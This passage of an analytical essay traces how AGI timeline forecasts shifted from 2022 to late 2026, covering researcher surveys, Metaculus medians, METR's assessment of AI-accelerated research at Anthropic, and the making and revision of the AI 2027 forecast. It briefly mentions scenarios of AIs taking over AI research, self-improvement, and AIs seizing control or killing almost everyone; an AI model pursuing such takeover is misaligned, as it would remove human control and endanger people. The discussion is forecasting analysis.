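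This argument rests on measured capability, which doesn't support the dates on its own. A model that stores more facts per connection may still be bad at other things that people do, and the comparison doesn't show whether closing the remaining gaps will take five years or fifty. Hinton's range was suitably wide. The argument does explain why a specialist might revise his forecast abruptly after years of steady progress, since Hinton had given up an assumption behind his earlier dates rather than simply seen one more improvement.

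### What moved the researchers

Researchers could have become more confident because they learned what the new models could do, used them, or saw others become more confident. The dates when different groups changed their forecasts rule out some combinations of these causes.

Before the summer of 2022, published results alone had little effect on the average machine-learning author's forecasts. By then GPT-3 was well known in the field, and in April 2022 Google had described PaLM, a much larger model that could explain jokes. But these authors' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was still about 2060. Metaculus users and Cotra, responding to much the same evidence, moved their forecasts earlier by a decade or more. They had particular reason to watch for such evidence and relate it to a date, which an author who works on one type of algorithm may not do until somebody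 asks.

The revisions made before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 can't have been a response to it, or to the public alarm of 2023, when prominent researchers signed two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI. Imitation is harder to rule out, even among forecasters who revised early, because Metaculus users can normally see the community's forecast while making their own.

Several events that could have changed the ESPAI respondents' forecasts happened between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and then GPT-4, which did much better on exams than earlier models. The letters appeared, Hinton left Google, and governments began discussing regulation. Grace and colleagues asked for dates but did not ask what had changed them. If they had recorded who used the models regularly and who had only read about them, researchers could compare the two groups.

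Forecasts for specific tasks moved proportionally less than the forecast for HLMI. If researchers had mainly been reacting to progress they could see for themselves, the task forecasts should have moved by at least the same proportion. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, and cutting a six-year wait by a third would bring a task two years closer. The 32 tasks in both rounds moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved later. That fits a general shift in mood better than a careful revision based on progress in particular tasks. However, the list includes physical tasks, such as folding laundry, on which chatbots had little bearing. Respondents also considered some of the other tasks nearly feasible already, so those dates had little room to move.

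In 2016, 67% of the researchers also said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. The share was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The rise from 2022 to 2023 was small, but the expected wait for HLMI fell by a third, so most of the revision probably did not come from what respondents saw in their own work. The new forecast was at least consistent with their view of their own fields, though. When Grace and colleagues extrapolated from each respondent's estimate of how far their area had come, the median area reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI directly.

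AI Impacts linked to earlier ESPAI results in its invitations, and anyone who followed the links in 2023 would have learned that colleagues expected HLMI around 2060. If respondents had been copying their peers' published answers, the median should have stayed near that date. They could still have been following Hinton or the signatories of the letters, whose views were far better known. This can be reasonable, because such people may know something that an ordinary author does not, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. If Hinton changed his forecast because of GPT-4, a researcher who had already taken GPT-4 into account should not change theirs again on hearing about Hinton.

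The December 2024 round is some evidence that publicity alone did not shorten the forecasts. The new sample's estimate of the remaining wait was at least another fifth shorter, although no launch in that period attracted as much attention as ChatGPT had. If the excitement of 2023 had affected researchers only briefly, their dates should have moved later as ChatGPT became familiar. However, a lasting change in what it was respectable to say about AI, or the drop in the response rate, could also have produced the shorter estimate.

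## The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Expected dates for AGI kept getting earlier for a few months after the December 2024 researcher survey. In the second half of 2025, many of the people who follow AI most closely moved their dates later, and from January 2026 they moved them earlier again. The Metaculus median for general AI moved more than two years later and then three years earlier within 22 months, whereas I. J. Good took eight years to postpone his forecast by sixteen years.

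### From o1 to the retreat

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, its first "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. The new models could solve mathematics and programming problems that earlier models had failed badly at.

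Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours has collected statements that company leaders made around that time. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses" in a data centre was quite likely within two or three years. In its review of expert forecasts, 80,000 Hours estimated that company leaders saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, but warned that the leaders' definition of AGI was unclear. In April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, reached a very large audience.

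Confidence fell over the summer and autumn. Many journalists took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled. People in the field also became less confident, but mostly for other reasons. On 17 October Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". When Patel asked what would take a decade, Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, 2025).

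According to Wiblin, the Metaculus median for general AI was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 roughly 13 months later, a slip of 28 months. On the constant-chance model, the passing of time accounts for 13 of those months, so only about 15 need another explanation. The median wait grew from six and a half years to nearly eight.

This loss of confidence was mild compared with earlier episodes. Wiblin cites an article by Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, about how short "long" timelines had become. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics, had once expected a machine that could replace a human worker to take decades, if it came at all, but in 2025 they were talking about ten years.

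### The early dates return

Wiblin recorded his account of the retreat on 29 January 2026 and added an update in February because opinion had already reversed. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and both companies claimed that their new models had helped to develop themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become popular over the winter holidays, including among people who don't program. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code took an hour to prototype a system whose design her team had explored for a year.

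Much of the excitement also concerned a single chart of AI models' "time horizons" by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news report of 25 February, said the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

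The best evidence that individuals changed their minds is FutureSearch's April 2026 comparison of repeat forecasters. Its chart covers thirteen named people, FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus community. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and the start of 2025. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved theirs later, as did Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, moved his earlier that year. Everyone who published a new date between January and April 2026, including the chart's author, chose an earlier one than before.

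The pattern is striking, but it is weak evidence because the sample is small and hand-picked and the definitions are only loosely matched. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* might compare one forecaster's date for a "superhuman coder" with another's for the automation of 99% of remote work. It also rounds the times at which people made their forecasts to four points, so some changes made in January 2026 appear under "late 2025". This matters because opinion was turning that month.

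People who changed their minds also had more reason to publish than people who looked at the new models and kept their old date. "Everyone who updated moved earlier" could therefore be true even if many others didn't move. The entries also overlap. Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster on the chart, Nikola Jurkovic, all worked with the AI Futures Project, and FutureSearch co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*. At least four of the fifteen entries come from people who had worked on the same forecasting models and read one another's arguments.

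On Metaculus, a much larger group answers fixed questions. The table takes its figures from Wiblin and from stored copies of the question pages, two of them kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

| Date of reading | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | December 2026 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – |
| End of October 2025 | – | October 2027 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | – |
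| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2028 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

The median for general AI did move earlier in February and March, in line with FutureSearch's individuals. It then moved later again, and by July was only about a year earlier than in January. The median for weakly general AI shows no return of confidence in this period. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* put the event almost exactly two years ahead in both December 2024 and October 2025, as did the site's question list in June 2026. The median date was receding by a year per year, as in the constant-chance model. Either the forecasters saw no relevant news in those eighteen months, which included the whole retreat and most of the return, or the good and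 bad news cancelled out.

The large change came between July and late October, when the median forecast for general AI moved almost two years earlier. Between June and October, the forecast wait for weakly general AI fell from two years to ten months. The number of people who had answered the question on general AI was about 1,900 in both June and October, so newcomers can't have contributed much. Either many existing forecasters changed their answers, or the site's weighting of recent forecasts gave a small active group most of the influence.

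### Autumn 2026

Two events in September could have moved forecasts. OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, though nobody had formally validated the proof by late October. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Because he heads a leading company, the essay was likely to make outsiders think transformative AI was near, even though a call to slow down is not a forecast and may reflect more concern about the size of a risk than its date.

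Anthropic invited METR staff to examine internal data and interview researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding dominated discussion for the rest of the month.

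The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

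The figure of 1.9 depends on several choices. Including models that Anthropic had not yet released raises it, and an earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes every developer's models, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also pointed out that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't settle any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help competitors speed up. He agreed with many of the conclusions but added, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly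 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

Later in the month OpenAI published richer data about itself. On a measure similar to METR's, it found only a small increase in its rate of progress, as reported in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have comparable models and use them in similar ways, but they got quite different results. Anthropic may be doing something that OpenAI isn't, it may have been catching up from a slower start, or one of the measurements may be wrong.

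Forecasters reacted mainly to the larger number. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), now put a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and called for a pause. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also called for a pause and thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Patel, whose podcast had been one of the main outlets for doubts in 2025, said on 13 November that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He recalled in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have said "at least the better part of a decade".

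Not everyone who worries about AI shared these views. Mother Jones found that even in this small circle, most people expected the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new dates were an improvement but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier.

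Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an incentive to describe its progress as fast, so confirmation from people it did not pay had some value as evidence. But forecasters who had already believed the company's figure learned little from METR's.

The disagreement at the end of November was narrower than a year before. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher known for expecting AGI late. They disagreed about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AIs using a fixed stock of chips improve themselves fast enough to make years of progress in months. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. An earlier interview with him on the same podcast was titled "AGI is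 still 30 years away".

### How the arguments for later dates have fared

The retreat of 2025 had reasons behind it, most of which Wiblin sets out, and enough has happened since to check them.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. AI companies hoped that a model trained on such problems would also get better at messy tasks with no easy check. They had some reason to, since training models to follow instructions had carried over remarkably well to requests of all kinds. This time the gains mostly did not carry over, and the models of 2025 were far better at mathematics but could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that he had moved his forecast later as a result, because broad transfer of skills had been one plausible route to unexpectedly fast progress.

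This claim about the models has held up fairly well. They became much better at long, independent work in 2026, but Wiblin attributes this to Anthropic training them on such work directly. The claim has held up less well as a reason to forecast late dates, because companies could make a lot of progress by training on more kinds of task.

Patel now argues that weak transfer may not matter much, since most AI research can be checked. His example is mathematics. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about trends in AI, had objected that current systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He says mathematicians care most about new concepts, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which it can test by experiment.

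The analogy between proving theorems and AI research is weakest on cost. A failed proof attempt wastes a little computing time, but a company can afford only a limited number of large training runs, so somebody has to judge which are worth doing. METR's interviews suggest that people were still making those judgements in October 2026. Anthropic's staff described research that advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through AI working alone.

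Reasoning models do better partly because they think for longer during inference, which is when a trained model is run. Wiblin reports that more than two-thirds of their improvement appeared to come from this longer thinking. A company can go from no thinking time to one minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to go on to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. The same worry applied to METR's chart, because models were completing longer tasks at rapidly rising cost, and some agents cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer. If progress depended on increasing inference this way, much of the gain of 2024 and 2025 would happen only once.

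Ord had done the most careful public analysis of these costs. In a reply that Wiblin added to his account in February, Epoch AI said that Ord had looked at the price of the best models at launch. The price of any given level of ability then falls five- to tenfold a year, as developers find more efficient methods and train smaller models to imitate larger ones. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, in late 2024. A year later it got the same performance for $11, about 400 times less.

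Some customers were also willing to pay far more than the argument assumed. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of AI use a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that expensive AI reasoning is worth buying for an AI company trying to build better AI, but it is much weaker evidence that it is worth buying for a law firm or a hospital. The deeper form of the argument, that progress depends on spending that can't grow at this rate forever, remains open. Wiblin expects this growth to become hard to sustain between 2028 and 2032, when AI would already be using a large share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff.

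Reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently. When a model learns to predict the next word, it learns something from every word. In reinforcement learning, it may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, not which step went wrong. Ord estimated that this kind of training might extract as little as a millionth as much information from each unit of computing as next-word prediction does. Companies had improved their models a lot by scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, but they could not scale it up another thousandfold.

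Epoch AI replied that the estimate relied on limited data about o1 and o3, and that methods had probably improved since. Several researchers made a more basic objection to Wiblin, that efficiency is the wrong measure if reinforcement learning lets models do things they could not do before with any amount of compute. Older models almost always failed at software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they reasoned, while newer ones often complete tasks that take a person hours.

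This method has not stopped producing gains as soon as predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged in October 2026 that reinforcement learning was still producing gains, as were larger training runs, longer thinking and better software around the models. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

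In 2025, Patel's main argument for expecting transformative AI later was that language models lack continual learning. A new employee improves over the first few months by learning what works in that particular job, but a language model learns only what fits into its working memory for the task. This limitation would explain why models were becoming useful only as fast as the sceptics had predicted, even though their abilities were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists had expected.

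Nobody in these debates claims that the problem has been solved. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that the missing abilities make models less productive at work, but he no longer infers that superintelligence will arrive late. He thinks companies can automate AI research first, and Kokotajlo expects the automated researchers to remove limitations of this kind quickly. The forecast now depends entirely on the claim about AI research. If Patel is wrong about that, his 2025 argument for a late date is as strong as it was before.

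**Slow gains from automated coding.** Software engineering is only part of AI research, so if AI did all of it, another part would soon limit progress. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code might need all that help just to keep progressing at its old pace.

METR's estimate is the first serious evidence against this argument from someone other than a developer. If Anthropic's progress really has doubled, mostly because of AI, then AI assistance has more than offset the growing difficulty. OpenAI's finding fits the argument much better, because the company's staff considered AI assistance very valuable but its models were improving only slightly faster than before.

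### Did opinion overshoot?

Wiblin thinks the shift from urgency in February 2025 to calm in October "probably overshot", and that the return to urgency in early 2026 probably overshot in the other direction. He says AI kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout these swings.

Measurements of AI progress do not support the idea of a slowdown in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5, the supposed disappointment, was in the middle of the faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which apparently began with the reasoning models. METR first estimated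 that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time for the models of 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

A forecaster in January 2025 who thought of AGI as a fixed score on Epoch's index, and expected scores to keep rising at the new rate, should not have changed her date, because scores did keep rising at that rate. If she had been unsure whether the faster trend would last, each further month of it should have moved her date earlier. The index therefore does not justify a later date in either case. Todd says he was unsure in this way, and that his early forecasts were too slow because he had assumed a trend halfway between the old and new ones.

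The forecasters who did push their dates back relied instead on arguments that the trend could not continue and on doubts about whether test scores meant much. The arguments about the trend have mostly failed so far, so the first half of Wiblin's claim looks right, at least with hindsight. By October 2026 the Metaculus median was back within a year of where it was at the start of 2025.

The doubts about test scores are harder to dismiss. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree because Erdil trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does as a guide to human-level machines. Revenue is one check that doesn't rely on tests. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, to $30 billion, so customers were finding more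 uses for the models while commentators complained that there were few. But models can sell well and still be far from able to do most human work.

The second half of the claim has held up less well. When Wiblin made it in February, he did not think anyone knew whether the underlying technology had sped up. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model scored unusually high on Epoch's index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offered several explanations. Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind, or might have used an unusual amount of computing power on one model and so brought future gains forward. Models might be acquiring general skills that would keep progress accelerating. Or AI might be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive, which Todd doubted. METR's estimate in November supported this last explanation. If METR is even roughly right,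 the people who became alarmed in February were reacting to something real. Many of them later moved their dates further in the same direction.

The mood in February may well have been "panicked", but the Metaculus median for general AI moved only 14 months earlier between January and mid-March, then reversed by five months. That swing is hard to call an overshoot, because by October the median was 22 months earlier than its March value.

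The evidence does not yet show whether the forecasts of November 2026 overshoot. If the speed of progress has doubled and stays at that level, the remaining wait is halved. Someone who had expected a superhuman AI researcher in the middle of 2030 should then expect one in about September 2028. A forecast of 2027 requires a further assumption, such as that AI-assisted research will keep speeding itself up, which is the point on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and the same calculation then gives dates from the summer of 2029 to the beginning of 2028.

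## AI 2027: how one forecast was made, received and revised

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates programming early in 2027 and by the end of that year builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than any person at every cognitive task. Its authors have since changed their own forecasts several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones, and have usually explained why. Newspapers in several countries reported the move to later dates and got much of it wrong.

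### Where the date came from

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. As Lifland recalls in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo thought that models were already good at most things except long projects, and that companies had barely begun to train them on those. Kokotajlo also couldn't think of a benchmark on which models would reach the top score later than 2027 if the trend continued. The project's calculations came later, and Lifland says the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning and did little to set the dates in the story.

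In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to 2028. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the story to make it more engaging, announced it in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. He explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

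A forecaster's most likely year can come well before her median. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, and she gives a 70% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. A story has to happen in a particular year, so choosing the most likely one is defensible. That choice is also the most likely to look like a failed prediction later, because forecasts like hers have a long tail of late dates.

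AI 2027 has two endings, one in which companies keep racing and AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, and one in which a short slowdown gives researchers just enough time to make the AIs safe. Lifland says one reason for the second ending was to keep readers from overestimating the team's confidence. But he thinks having the year in the title helped focus attention on the date more than the team had expected.

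### The model and its critics

The fullest technical criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It examines the calculations behind the forecast's first milestone, a "superhuman coder" that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

The simpler of the project's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons. It assumed that AI could complete tasks of 15 minutes with 80% reliability in early 2025, and that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% probability to steady exponential growth and another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On the superexponential curve, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

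4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median was 2035.

The curve also hides disagreement about how good a superhuman coder has to be. Lifland required a time horizon of ten years of work, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic required only a month and a half. With 2,000 working hours in a year, steady doubling reaches these two thresholds after about 73 and 45 months. On the superexponential curve it takes about 37 and 29 months, so an eightyfold difference in the standard makes only eight months' difference to the date. (These figures leave out a further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.)

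Lifland's main argument for such a curve is that an AI better than people at every task could do tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it does not determine when or by how much. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months of work by then.

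Titotal also found that the project's write-up and its code did not match. In the write-up, the preferred method appeared to start by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fit had "informed" those choices. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

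Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but defended the modelling. Lifland replied that even without the superexponential curve, the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In his AXRP interview, he accepted some of the technical objections but rejected the view that such modelling has little value. Others took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but defended the use of imperfect models, and *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

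The critique undermines the model's apparent precision much more than it undermines the claim that 2027 was possible. It also influenced co-author Lifland, who moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

### The revisions

The forecasts made after 2025 concern slightly different events from the original ones. The project replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which is further off, must by Lifland's definition exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median one.

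The table separates the story and the model's default output from what each author believed. Its sources are the project's updates, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's interview and, for the default output, a Japanese article by Isshiki (一色).

| Date | Whose figure | Automated coder | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
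| April 2025 | The story | Early 2027 | – | End of 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median | – | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Lifland's median | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | Model's default output | May 2031 | – | July 2034 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | December 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | Lifland's median | Early 2032 | January 2035 | About 2036 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | – |
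| April 2026 | Lifland's median | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | November 2027 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Lifland's median | January 2030 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead's median | January 2029 | – | – |
| November 2026 | All authors | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |

By August 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with another researcher. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland moved his median to 2035 that month, based on early results from the new model, which the project released in December.

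In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) returned to earlier dates and gave four main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They adopted METR's revised measurements, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his move from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, and the rest mostly from measured progress.

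In August the forecasters added two methods that do not rely on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it also counts AI's contribution to AI research.

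The result depends heavily on an uplift that nobody has measured well. METR estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but thought this was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. If the figure were 1.04, the same calculation would give spring 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods produced nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

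In August the forecasters also began estimating how soon the milestones could arrive if nobody deliberately slowed down, after realising that they had not been clear about this condition before. Some of the difference from earlier forecasts may therefore come from the new condition. Even under the same condition, they disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

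The November update came less than three months later, after METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. A result that improbable is a reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both, and Lifland and colleagues mostly doubted the model. They tried several other extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these relied on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data had come from separate companies.

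### Grading the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their scenario. They estimated how fast reality was moving relative to each measurable prediction, and put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's.

Individual results varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Because of the faulty graph, the result for time horizons depended on which forecast was used. They were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published.

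The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category. At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months between publication and full coding automation become 32, which moves coding automation to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

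A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The objection is serious because, in the scenario, that boost leads from automated coding to superintelligence. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is better evidence of practical usefulness than a test score, but it doesn't measure the boost to research.

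A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the pace to 75%, and the August grading put it at 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from the authors dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss. They also recorded misses that can't be expressed as a pace. For instance, China had not consolidated its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than in the story. In November they put AI's acceleration of research, one of the measures furthest behind in August, five months ahead of the story. Actual progress can't explain all of that change in three months, so much of it must come from the new estimate.

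People who grade their own forecast have an obvious interest in grading it favorably. The AI Futures Project's website introduces Kokotajlo partly through a 2021 scenario that "held up well", so his reputation depends to some extent on his record. Yet he publicly moved his dates later more than a year before 2027, and he and Lifland chose the less flattering way of combining their results. Concern for their reputations does not seem to have kept them from moving their dates later. It's harder to know whether it made the return to 2027 easier, because METR's report would have given them good reason to move earlier anyway.

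### News of a delay

In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported on the new model under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In its correction, the AI Futures Project listed errors it had found in that article and in others from the *Independent*, *Inc.*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Several of the articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Four of the five compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's default output, which they treated as Kokotajlo's view. That output used Lifland's estimates, because he was the first author.

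Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. If his yearly chance had stayed constant, the passing of time alone would have accounted for nine months of that shift. His most likely year had moved only from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or new most likely years. They also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's estimates, which made misattribution less likely but meant that visitors now saw the dates of the author who expected AGI soonest.

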